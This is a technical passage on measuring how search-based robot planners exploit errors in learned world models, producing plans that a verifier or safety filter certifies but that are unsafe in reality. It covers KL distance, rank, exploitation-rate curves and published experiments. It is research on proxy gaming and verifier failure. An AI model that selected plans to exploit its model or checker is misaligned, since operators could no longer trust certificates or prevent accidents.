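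Verification is also a form of selection. According to OpenAI's post, a sampler that returns the first draw to fall in a chosen set has a KL distance of −ln w from the base distribution, where w is the share of base draws in the set. If a verifier certifies one base plan in a hundred, a planner that returns the first certified plan is 4.6 nats from the base plan distribution before it has optimized anything.

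### KL distance for other planners

CEM has no such formula, because its final distribution depends on the shape of the predicted cost and on which random samples are kept each round. The KL distance between its final and starting Gaussians is easy to calculate. If the starting distribution has mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ in some coordinate, and the final one has μ and σ, that coordinate contributes ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½. But the total depends heavily on when the search stops. In the ten-number illustration, with the mean at the ideal plan in both cases, the total is 23 nats when the spread has shrunk to 0.1 and 46 nats at 0.01. If the planner always executes that mean, the distribution for the run is a single point and its KL distance from a Gaussian is infinite.

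A tester could instead run the planner many times on the same task with different random seeds, then train a classifier to tell its plans from base plans. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, its log odds for a plan estimate the log ratio of the plan's probability under the planner to its probability under the base distribution. Averaging these log odds over the planner's plans estimates the KL distance. This works only while the two sets of plans overlap. At 20 nats, a typical planner output is hundreds of millions of times more likely under the planner than under the base distribution, so a sample of a million base plans will probably contain nothing like it. A cruder option is to sort plans into a few categories, such as which doorway the robot uses, and calculate the KL distance between the category frequencies. Grouping plans never increases the KL distance, so this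 gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

Gradient planners pose a different difficulty, because the probability of a given result is hard to compute. One baseline in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* starts from 300 action sequences, improves each with 10 gradient steps on the predicted cost, and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. To compute the probability of a result, one must trace it back through all 10 steps to every starting sequence that could have produced it, then account for the selection among 300.

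Blockwise best-of-n, a simple kind of tree search, has a known upper bound on its KL distance from the base distribution. The planner draws n versions of the next block of steps, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL distance is at most the average number of blocks times the value of the best-of-n formula. For ten-block plans with n = 10, the bound is 14.0 nats, and the planner scores only 100 blocks per plan. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 3.4 million complete plans for the formula to give 14.0 nats. The theorem doesn't cover searches that return to branches set aside earlier.

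### Comparing optimizers by KL distance

Even an exact KL distance would not make different optimizers comparable. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises and then falls at much larger KL distances under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL distance grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last one, and without a KL penalty the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

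Gao and colleagues give two reasons why KL distance fails as a common measure. One is that a policy can change a great deal in ways unrelated to the reward. Suppose the warehouse robot has a status lamp, which the base distribution turns on or off at random in each of 20 steps. A planner that always chooses the same lamp pattern adds 20·ln 2, or 13.9 nats, of KL distance without changing its routes, which is more than best-of-a-million sampling achieves.

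Conversely, a small shift from the base distribution can greatly increase crashes if it favors the routes through the missing wall. Best-of-10 raises the chance of such a route from 0.1% to 1.0% and moves 1.4 nats from the base distribution. A planner that made only the wall routes ten times more likely, and left the others in their old proportions, would crash just as often but move only 0.014 nats. KL distance limits how likely a rare plan can become, but best-of-n stays well inside that limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that when a proxy's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies do arbitrarily well on the penalized objective with almost no gain in true utility.

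Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance gives clean trends within one method but is unsuitable for comparing amounts of optimization between methods.

### Compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a planner performs. Testers often approximate it by running time on fixed hardware. For CEM with a learned world model, it is roughly the number of predictor calls times the operations per call, plus the operations needed to encode camera images.

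This total includes compute unrelated to planner strength. With a predictor ten times larger, the same search takes about ten times as much compute, and the planner has different errors to exploit. Some of the compute may also be wasted. Li and colleagues noticed that several planners re-encode the current observation and the goal in every round, although neither changes during a search. Storing the two results left every measured task outcome unchanged and made a 30-round search up to 2.45 times faster.

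Run-time compute also excludes the compute used in training. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) compares CEM with a network trained to output actions directly, without any search. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the best of 12 CEM settings succeeded 90% of the time against the network's 84.2%, but took 35 times as long to plan. On the other three tasks, no CEM setting matched the network, even with budgets ranging from 60 to 30,000 plans. A tester who used run-time compute to rank these planners by strength would put the network last.

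Compute is a useful measure because forecasters can project it. Hardware prices and spending plans give some idea of how much compute a planner might use in five years, and nothing comparable exists for KL distance. To turn such a projection into an exploitation rate, however, a forecaster must also assume how much search the compute will allow and how much of that search will be useful. The useful share varies widely between tasks. Li and colleagues looked for reduced budgets that kept success close to that of the full search, and the ones they chose ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full budget, depending on the world model and the task.

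### Predicted score and rank

Another possible axis is the predicted score of the chosen plan, which is available for every planner that searches a world model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL distance. Reinforcement learning still began with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

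Predicted scores are comparable only within one world model and one objective, because the same improvement in predicted cost can mean real progress in one model and none in another. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) tests two versions of a learned model on 30 scenes. For each scene, it draws 64 action sequences, executes them in a simulator and compares the results with the planner's predicted costs. On the easy version of the task, the average rank correlation between predicted costs and simulator results was 0.84 for one model and −0.02 for the other.

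The predicted score can also be confounded with the outcome. In the warehouse, routes through the missing wall score better than all others. A plot of crash rate against the predicted score of each chosen route would therefore jump from 0 to 100%, however the planner searches. It would not show how much search the planner needs to reach that jump.

Rank avoids several of these problems. Let q be the share of base plans that score at least as well as the planner's choice. Its strength is then log₂(1/q) bits, so each additional bit halves the share of base plans that do as well. For best-of-n the average q is 1/(n + 1), which makes the strength about log₂ n bits:

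| Plans drawn (n) | KL distance (nats) | Strength by rank (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10.0 |
| 9,000 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 15.9 |

To measure rank for any other planner, a tester scores a large sample of base plans in the same world model and counts how many score as well as the planner's choice. This needs no probabilities, and the result doesn't depend on the units of cost or the lamp pattern. In the two CEM illustrations above, the same settings give about 9 bits on the one-number cost and more than 35 bits on the ten-number cost.

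Rank is hard to measure for strong planners. If none of a million plans sampled from the base distribution matches the planner's choice, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the planner's strength exceeds about 18 bits. Rank also depends on the base distribution, so a planner that starts from a better distribution will look weaker if the tester uses that distribution as the base.

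### Choosing an axis

A tester should fit each curve to results from one optimizer, varying a single setting, such as n or the number of rounds, while holding the world model, horizon and base plan distribution fixed. At each setting, the tester should report the number of plans scored, the compute, the average predicted score, the rank and, where a formula or bound exists, the KL distance. Results from CEM and best-of-n should not be fitted with a single curve, even if both have a KL value.

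The tester can then plot the exploitation rate against each measure and see whether the conclusion holds. A flat stretch stays flat on any of these axes, but its apparent length can change. Suppose best-of-n with 1,000 equally likely routes shows a constant crash rate from n = 10,000 to n = 1,000,000. The budget grows a hundredfold, but the true KL distance is 6.9 nats at both ends because the planner was already choosing the top-scoring route almost every time. In CEM, extra rounds may only narrow the final distribution around a plan that no longer changes. The KL distance between its Gaussians then keeps rising, while the predicted score and rank of the executed plan stay the same. In both cases, the flat stretch doesn't show how a stronger planner would behave.

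## Counting exploited plans, and what longer search has done in learned world models

The exploitation rate is the share of certified plans that are unsafe. Published experiments often use a different denominator, which can change whether a planner appears to become safer or more dangerous as its search grows stronger.

The table below uses invented counts. A planner runs on 1,000 tasks at each of two search budgets and returns one plan per task. The verifier checks each plan, and the robot executes only the certified ones. The tester also runs the planner's intermediate plans in the ground truth and records which tasks at least one of them solved safely.

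| Invented counts | Less search | More search |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Certified plans | 800 | 400 |
| Unsafe certified plans | 16 | 12 |
| Tasks an earlier plan had solved | 500 | 600 |
| Unsafe certified plans on those tasks | 5 | 6 |
| **Unsafe share of all plans** | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| **Unsafe share of certified plans** | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| **Unsafe share of tasks already solved** | 1.0% | 1.0% |

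With more search, the unsafe share of all plans falls, but only because the verifier rejects more of them. An operator can use this figure to estimate how many accidents to expect per task attempted. The unsafe share of certified plans rises, and this figure shows how far to trust a certificate. The unsafe share of tasks already solved stays the same. It measures how often the planner replaced a good plan with a dangerous one, and it excludes every task on which the planner never had a good plan.

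Even the share of certified plans that exploit the model can mislead, because the tasks with certified plans differ between the two budgets. If the verifier stops certifying plans for easy tasks at the larger budget, the share can rise from 2% to 3% without any task becoming more dangerous. A tester can check for this by recomputing the share on only the tasks that have a certified plan at both budgets.

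Some planners check safety while they search. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes a constrained version of CEM that refits its distribution only to trajectories whose predicted safety cost is below a limit, and treats these predictions as exact. If a planner used a verifier this way, nearly all the plans it returned would be certified, and the first two percentages in the table would be nearly equal. The verifier's decisions would also guide the search, so the planner would have thousands of chances to find a plan that is safe only in the model.

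Some unsafe certified plans would also occur without search. In the warehouse illustration, one in a thousand random routes hits the missing wall before the planner selects anything. Only the rise above this rate is due to selection, so a curve should include a point for plans drawn at random from the base distribution.

### Why a certified plan was unsafe

A certified plan can be unsafe because the world model is wrong, but also because the specification is incomplete or execution departs from the plan. When the warehouse robot hits the wall missing from its map, the model's dynamics are wrong. If the robot leaves its box in front of a fire exit, the model may have predicted this correctly, but the specification forbids only collisions. If a turn command arrives late and the robot clips a shelf that the plan would have avoided, the model and the specification were adequate, and the fault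 lay in execution.

Only the wall is a case of exploiting the world model. A planner can also exploit a gap in the specification, but a more accurate model would not prevent that. Execution faults may also become more common with stronger search, because a planner that minimizes distance will often pass closer to obstacles and leave less room for a late turn. A rising curve alone therefore does not show that the planner is finding errors in the model.

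Wang and colleagues attribute each failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information became wrong, and treat later errors as consequences. If the robot applied a different action from the one planned, the fault is in execution, but if it applied the planned action and the world responded differently than predicted, the fault is in the dynamics. A dynamics error caused by bad training data counts as a data fault. For an exploitation rate, it makes sense to group data and dynamics faults, because both give the planner wrong predictions that it can select for. A wrong starting state, such as one that omits an obstacle the robot has lost track of, belongs in the same group for the same reason.

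A tester could sort unsafe plans with the following proposed procedure, which assumes a simulator that can replay a plan exactly.

1. Replay the planned actions without delays or other execution faults. If the outcome is now safe, the cause was execution.
2. If it is still unsafe, check the true trajectory against the written specification. If the trajectory satisfies the specification, the specification omits the hazard.
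3. If the true trajectory violates the specification, check the predicted one. If the prediction satisfies it, the world model was wrong. If the prediction violates it too, the verifier should have rejected the plan and has a bug.

One plan can have two faults, for example when the model mispredicts the robot's path and the real path meets a hazard that the specification omits. Sorting faults by cause is harder on a real robot. Wang and colleagues say that fully attributing a fault requires records of the observations, state estimates, predicted alternatives, selected and executed actions, and feedback. The records must also show when a safety system replaced the planned action, or the tester will compare the prediction for one action with the outcome of another. When the records are not enough to identify the cause, Wang and colleagues leave it unresolved.

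### Failed plans are not the same as unsafe plans

Most experiments with learned world models record whether a plan reached its goal. A plan can miss the goal harmlessly or reach it by a route that would injure someone, so the failure rate can be higher or lower than the rate of unsafe plans.

The difference matters most when the planner gets another try. With DINO-WM on the Wall task, CEM's first plan solved 54% of the problems under the standard replanning procedure, and 88% were solved by the end of the second. Replanning can often make up for a missed goal, but it can't undo a crash. The failure data still show whether more search leads a planner towards plans that the model mispredicts, and a planner has to find such a plan before it can exploit a verified model.

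### Executing the plan after every round of search

Tian and colleagues have the most detailed measurements. On Wall, they ran CEM on 148 pairs of start and goal positions for the usual 30 rounds, sampling 300 action sequences in each round and refitting the distribution to the best 30. After every round, they executed the distribution's mean from the original start and compared the cost the model had predicted with the true cost. They computed the true cost by applying the same formula to the image of the state the simulator reached.

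The true cost rose after round 11, as success fell from its peak of 56%. Extending the search from 30 to 60 rounds lowered success further, from 39% to 28%, while the predicted cost kept falling. With LeWorldModel, success fell much less, from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms. Across the three tasks, the search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

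Tripling the number of sequences per round on Wall, while keeping 30 rounds, gave 45% success. Success was thus 39% with 9,000 plans scored, 28% with 18,000 and 45% with 27,000. Tian and colleagues found no significant gain from either kind of increase. But if a tester plotted all three results on one axis labelled "search budget", exploitation would appear to rise and then fall, when the two increases had changed the planner in different ways.

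They use the name adversarial rate for the share of problems solved in some round that the final plan fails. Their thirteen combinations include a third released model, JEPA-WM:

| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel | CEM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
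| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | CEM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | LeWorldModel | CEM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | CEM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
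| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The world model matters as much as the task, since CEM lost 52% on Wall with DINO-WM and 14% with JEPA-WM. MPPI's softer selection didn't reduce losses, and on Wall MPPI did worse than CEM with both models. The zeros at the bottom don't rule out losses, because with none in 46 problems, the true rate could still be about 6%.

The success rate after each round is a better measure to plot against search length than the adversarial rate, which can rise even when longer search does no harm. Suppose each round's plan solves a problem with probability 80%, independently of the other rounds. After 30 rounds almost every problem has been solved at least once, and the final plan fails 20% of them, so the adversarial rate is 20%. Real CEM plans change much less from round to round, but the data show some of this effect. On Cube, the final plan failed 25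 problems that an earlier plan had solved, yet the number solved fell by only about 8 from its peak. On Wall, the corresponding figures are 64 and 25. The adversarial rate's denominator, the number of problems solved at least once, can also only grow as the search gets longer, while the success rate's denominator is always the full set of problems.

### Evidence that the model's errors caused the decline

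The lost problems could have causes other than model error. Tian and colleagues point out that the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one on every problem where they could compare the two (61 on Wall and 21 on Cube). This is weak evidence of model error, because predicted cost falls so steeply during the search that almost any later plan would have a lower predicted cost.

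A better test is to check how the planner ranks its candidates. On Wall, they executed 50 candidates from the same round and compared differences in predicted cost with differences in true cost. At round 10, on average, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates carried over to the true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, so CEM's choices were based mostly on the model's errors.

Repairing the model gave the clearest evidence in these experiments that wrong dynamics caused plans to fail. In the Wall data, the agent moves two units in the images for each unit of action, but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position, and the failing plans exploited this error with actions that were too large. With the planner and tasks unchanged, fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success after 30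 rounds from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. In a comparison on 50 problems, success was 84% after fine-tuning on corrected labels and 42% after the same fine-tuning on the original ones, so the extra training can't explain the improvement.

This repair also required someone to find the error. If the failing plans looked unusual, an operator could discard them without knowing what was wrong with the model. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that CEM had solved at some point, checking whether various scores could separate later plans that failed from those that still succeeded. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

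| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The scores based on predictions do little better than chance. This makes sense because CEM selects plans whose predicted end looks like the goal, so the predicted ends of failing plans look normal. All but one of these predicted ends on Wall, and 95% on Cube, were as close to the training data as real images are. A verifier that checks only the predicted trajectory has the same limitation.

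Tian and colleagues clipped every sampled action to the range found in the training data, which helped only in part. The adversarial rate fell from 52% to 37% on Wall and from 7% to 1% on TwoRoom, but stayed at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of actions had been out of range. On Cube, the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Clipping also lowered the final plan's success rate on TwoRoom from 77% to 70%.

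Their own remedy adds a consistency check to the planning objective. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them, and the objective penalizes the plan when its actions disagree with this estimate. The check only has to make bad plans score worse than good ones, not identify them as bad. It raised success on Wall to 76% and lowered the adversarial rate to 10%. But success with the check was only 65% when the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30. The difference may be noise, since 11 points on 148 problems is only about twice the standard error, but it would also be expected if the planner had begun to exploit the check. The extra rounds made almost no difference on Cube and TwoRoom.

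### Results that complicate the pattern

A planner that stops improving may still be exploiting its model. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* presents RP1, a neural network that repeatedly revises a single plan using the plan's predicted value and the gradient of that value. RP1's success improved with more revision steps up to eight, and further steps made no noticeable difference. The paper reports this in one sentence and gives no curve.

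This plateau doesn't necessarily contradict the results on Wall, because the step count leaves out RP1's training, which had already tuned the revision rule against the same frozen world model. RP1's clipped actions also stay near the training data. The paper also found exploitation at the plateau. On Cube with LeWorldModel, some failed plans relied on grasps that missed the cube but that the model predicted would attach it to the arm. The researchers ran the trained planner, fine-tuned the model on the results, and retrained the planner, which raised success from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another model. The planner was therefore exploiting model errors even where RP1's success rate was flat, though that rate doesn't measure safety.

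Search can also hurt performance when the dynamics model is accurate. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added MPPI to MR.Q, an algorithm that normally acts without search. MR.Q performed worse on 16 of 17 tasks, and its normalized score on one group of benchmarks fell from 1.46 to 0.67. TD-MPC2, a similar algorithm built around search, had comparable prediction errors but improved on most tasks with the same MPPI procedure.

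Chang and colleagues attribute the damage to the value function, a network that estimates the reward after the three steps that the planner simulates. MR.Q trains this network on actions from its ordinary policy, but MPPI picks other actions, whose values the network tends to overestimate. When they trained ten value networks, always used the lowest estimate, and made a few smaller changes, search became useful and the score rose to 1.54. Replacing the minimum with a less pessimistic combination of the estimates removed much of the gain.

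The planner is still exploiting an overestimate, but one in the value network rather than the dynamics. A safety proof about the predicted trajectory wouldn't depend on the value network, so in a verified system this error would mainly produce certified plans that perform badly. The experiment also gives no points for a curve of exploitation against planner strength. It compares search with no search rather than small budgets with large ones, and search was also on during training, where it changed the data that the networks learned from.

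The same paper gives a simple example of search failing with a perfect model. An agent must choose the one correct action out of ten at every step, and any mistake ends its chance of a reward. A planner that samples m random sequences of n steps finds a successful one with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻ⁿ)^m. With 1,000 samples, this probability is 63% for three steps and about one in ten million for ten. These failures involve no model error, and more search can only reduce them. A tester who counted every failed plan as exploitation would therefore wrongly conclude that more search reduces exploitation.

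Poor results may also come from the scoring rule. Many controllers plan a long sequence of actions, execute only the first part and then plan again. Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* shows that scoring such a plan by its predicted final state can make a usable world model look bad, because the controller never carries out the plan to that point. Scoring the predicted state at the end of the executed part instead repaired performance on PushT and TwoRoom. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiments because they execute the whole plan.

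### Safety violations at two search budgets

Few published experiments vary the search budget and count safety violations instead of missed goals. Younger (2026) reports one in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*. A simulated robot must reach a series of goals without entering marked hazards, and on the harder of two tasks it must also avoid touching vases. An episode ends at the first violation. The robot plans with a world model trained on recorded data, executes the first action of its plan, and plans again.

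The model includes a learned barrier, a network that estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. A plan passes the barrier check if, at every predicted step, the robot's clearance beyond a chosen safety margin shrinks by no more than 5%. MPPI and CEM rank plans that pass above those that don't. This safety filter has no proof behind it, so passing it is weaker than having a certificate.

Younger ran both planners for six rounds per search, with either 512 or 65,536 sequences in each round. On the easier task, the violation rate rose from 23% to 24% for MPPI and from 18% to 26% for CEM. On the harder task, the rate hardly changed. The main results pool 120 episodes per task for each planner. If each of these rates also comes from 120 episodes, the standard error of a difference is about 5 percentage points, so even CEM's increase could be chance. Two budgets are also too few to show the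 shape of the curve relating violation rate to search size.

The study's own planner, successive convexification, uses gradients. It replaces the planning problem with a simpler convex approximation around the current plan, solves it, and repeats from the new plan. A gradient method might find model errors that random sampling misses, so Younger tested this by subtracting the return the robot received from the return its plan had predicted. At a horizon of 10 steps, the gap was between 2.05 and 2.19 for every planner. When the gradient planner started from a small MPPI search, its gap was within the range of the sampling planners at horizons of 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30.

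Younger concludes that there is no evidence of extra exploitation by this planner. That conclusion is based on differences between planners, so it does not establish how much they all exploit the model. Some of the shared gap is expected, because the training method deliberately fits the value network to better-than-average outcomes. The measure also concerns reward, so it can miss a plan that earns the predicted reward but crosses a hazard.

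Weak search also led to violations. In the main comparison, the gradient planner had violations in 58% of episodes when it started from its previous plan and in 21% when it started from the MPPI search. A method that only improves its current plan can get stuck near an unsafe one. If the verifier rejected these unsafe plans, as it should, the exploitation rate would leave out many of the resulting violations. A count over all plans would include them and could make stronger search look safer.

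This distinction matters a great deal in Younger's data, because the robot acts even when its plan fails the barrier check. Across six world models and four safety margins, between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came within ten steps after a plan that had failed the check. A system that executed only accepted plans would have had to stop or do something else when those plans failed. The remaining violations, in which every plan over the preceding ten steps had passed, are the nearest published equivalent of unsafe certified plans. Their most likely cause is errors in the learned dynamics or the learned distance, because the simulation has no hardware to introduce execution faults and the barrier covers the same hazards that count as violations.

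With 512 sequences per round, the two sampling planners had 5 and 6 of these violations in 720 episodes each. With 65,536 sequences, they had 7 and 13. The gradient planner had 12, and Younger found no significant difference between it and any of the others. Together, the sampling planners had 11 violations at the small budget and 20 at the large one. If the budget made no difference and the violations were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. Exploitation would produce a difference in this direction, but the counts are too small to establish one. If the true rates are close to the observed 0.8% and 1.4% of episodes, a new experiment would need about 4,300 episodes at each budget, three times as many as Younger ran, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

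## Which curve to fit to an exploitation rate

Suppose a tester has repeated an experiment like Younger's at many search budgets and wants to fit a curve to the exploitation rates. The reward-model formulas are unsuitable because they describe an average score, which can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a rate. For instance, the best-of-n formula d(α − βd) gives −3 when α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 6.

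An average score also mixes how often exploitation happens with how much harm it does, so a tester can't recover the rate from the average. The average falls by 0.1 whether 1% of the chosen plans lose 10 points each or 10% lose 1 point each.

A logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so it would keep the reward formula in range. It is a useful baseline, but nothing about planning implies that the exploitation rate should follow a logistic curve. It is better to derive a curve from each way that search finds exploits.

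### One rare exploit

In what follows, an exploit is a certified plan that is unsafe in the ground truth, and an honest plan is a certified plan that is safe. Take best-of-n with independent draws, and suppose that each draw is an exploit with probability p, that exploits always outscore honest plans, and that the verifier accepts every plan. The warehouse calculation then gives the exploitation rate for any p:

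r(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001, the exploitation rate is 1% at n = 100 draws, 9.5% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000. While np is small, the rate is close to np, so doubling the number of draws roughly doubles the rate. Raising the rate from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many draws. On a KL axis, each additional nat multiplies a low rate by about 2.7, because n is roughly e^(KL + 1).

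If the verifier rejects some plans and the planner discards them before choosing, the formula still holds, but n is the number of certified draws and p is the share of certified base plans that are exploits.

If the formula is right, a plot of ln(−ln(1 − r)) against ln n is a straight line with slope 1. A slope below 1 suggests that p differs between tasks.

### Different odds on different tasks

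On some warehouse tasks many routes cross the missing wall, and on others almost none do. A convenient model for this variation is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1) for positive constants a and b. The unexploited share U(n), meaning the share of tasks on which n draws include no exploit, is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over this distribution:

U(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ · p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1) dp / B(a, b) = B(a, b + n) / B(a, b)

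B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. In terms of gamma functions, the result is:

U(n) = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + n)/Γ(a + b + n)]

The second ratio approaches n^(−a) as n grows, so the unexploited share eventually falls as a power of n. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the same law for language models that attempt a problem repeatedly. They note that halving the remaining share takes 2^(1/a) times as many draws, or 4 times as many when a = 0.5.

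The Beta distribution isn't essential. For large n, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so only tasks with very small p still matter. If the density of p near zero is C·p^(a−1), substituting z = np gives:

U(n) ≈ C·n^(−a) ∫₀^∞ z^(a−1)·e^(−z) dz = C·Γ(a)·n^(−a)

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives this short derivation. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves the result and, under mild conditions, its converse, so a power law in n implies a power-law density of p near zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if the density of p falls to zero faster than any power of p as p approaches zero, U(n) falls faster than any power of n. The exponent therefore depends on the tasks where exploits are rarest, which are also the tasks where a tester sees the fewest exploits.

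Some tasks may have no exploit. If their share is π₀, the rate levels off at 1 − π₀ however many plans the planner draws. The table below compares the three cases using invented numbers, with an average p of 0.0001 in every column. The Beta column uses a = 0.5 and b = 4,999.5. In the last column, half the tasks have p = 0.0002 and the rest have no exploit.

| Plans drawn (n) | Same p on every task | p follows a Beta distribution | Half the tasks have no exploit |
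|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 42% | 43% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 78% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 93% | 50% |

Up to n = 10,000, the last two columns differ by less than one percentage point, and a tester would need tens of thousands of tasks to distinguish the two curves using only the average rate. But as n increases further, one curve keeps rising toward 100%, while the other is already close to its maximum.

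### When honest plans overtake exploits

These curves can only rise, because they assume that the planner chooses an exploit whenever it draws one. Without that assumption, a planner may draw an exploit and still choose an honest plan.

For best-of-n, the rank u of the chosen plan has density n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of base plans with a lower predicted score. Let e(u) be the share of exploits among plans of rank u. The exploitation rate is then:

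r(n) = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1)·e(u) du

As n grows, this average gives more weight to the highest ranks, so the rate approaches the share of exploits among the highest-scoring plans. If none of those plans are exploits, the rate eventually falls.

Suppose that exploits make up 0.1% of base plans and outscore everything except a rare honest shortcut, which makes up 0.01%. The planner chooses an exploit if its n draws include at least one exploit and no shortcut, which has probability 0.9999ⁿ − 0.9989ⁿ. This is 9% at n = 100, peaks at 72% near n = 2,400, and falls to 37% at n = 10,000 and less than 0.01% at n = 100,000. A tester who stopped at 2,400 draws would expect the rate to approach 100%, and one who started at 10,000 would conclude that more search makes the planner safer.

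Language models can generate correct answers much more often than majority voting selects them. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a small model to each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%, and majority voting reached that level after about 64 samples. They also prove that when a problem's most common answer is wrong, voting gets worse with more samples, while the chance of having drawn a correct answer approaches 1. A planner selects by predicted score instead of by vote, so its limit depends on how the world model ranks the best plans.

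### Selection on noisy scores

The rare-exploit formula also connects to the reward curves through the optimizer's curse. For N candidates with similar real costs and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ, the planner overestimates its chosen plan by about σ√(2 ln N). The chance that one error exceeds x is roughly e^(−x²/(2σ²)), ignoring a slowly changing factor. The expected number of errors above x is about N times this, which equals 1 when x = σ√(2 ln N), so the largest error is about that size.

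The overestimate is about σ√(2(d² + 1)), where d is the square root of the KL distance, and is nearly linear in d for larger d. Jia and colleagues also prove that the chosen plan's real cost exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average, if the candidate set is fixed and the errors are independent of the real costs and have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones.

A limit on average cost does not limit how often the plan is unsafe. Suppose a plan is unsafe when the model underestimates its cost by more than a safety margin m. The planner picks the candidate with the largest error, so its plan is unsafe if any of the N errors exceeds m. The rate of unsafe plans is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the chance that a single error exceeds m. For Gaussian errors, p = 0.0001 corresponds to a margin of 3.7σ. The largest error grows slowly and smoothly with N, but the rate climbs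 from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in N, as the largest error passes the margin.

Heavy-tailed errors change these conclusions. Under Gaussian errors, doubling a 3.7σ margin cuts p to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the planner would need about 14 trillion draws to reach a rate of 50%. If the chance of an error above x instead falls as 1/x², doubling the margin cuts p only to 0.000025, and 28,000 draws are enough. The largest error also grows much faster with N in the heavy-tailed case, rising tenfold as N increases from 100 to 10,000, compared with about 40% under Gaussian errors.

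If the error has heavy enough tails, the plan with the best predicted score gets almost all of that score from error. If the errors are also independent of real quality, choosing that plan does little better than picking one at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* reports this result in a synthetic experiment with the Lévy distribution. The effect on the exploitation rate depends on what makes plans unsafe. If the error hides the hazard, as when a wall is missing from the model, the rate approaches 1. If safety is independent of the error, the rate approaches the share of unsafe plans in the base plan distribution, which may be small.

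A tester can estimate how heavy the tail is by executing a sample of base plans and comparing predicted with real costs. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) gives the usual formula, the generalized Pareto distribution. Of the errors above a high threshold u, the share that also exceeds x is about (1 + γ(x − u)/s)^(−1/γ), where s sets the scale. A positive γ means a heavy tail, a value near zero means a light tail like the Gaussian's, and a negative value means errors have a maximum. Only the few largest errors contribute to the estimate. A sample of 1,000 plans will probably miss an exploit with a base probability of 1 in 10,000, so a small fitted γ can't rule one out.

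### Search budget as time

When medical researchers study survival times, they call an observation censored if the patient's death had not occurred by the time observation stopped. A tester can treat the search budget as time and the first exploit drawn on a task as the event. A task with no exploit after 10,000 draws is then censored at 10,000 and should not be counted as safe.

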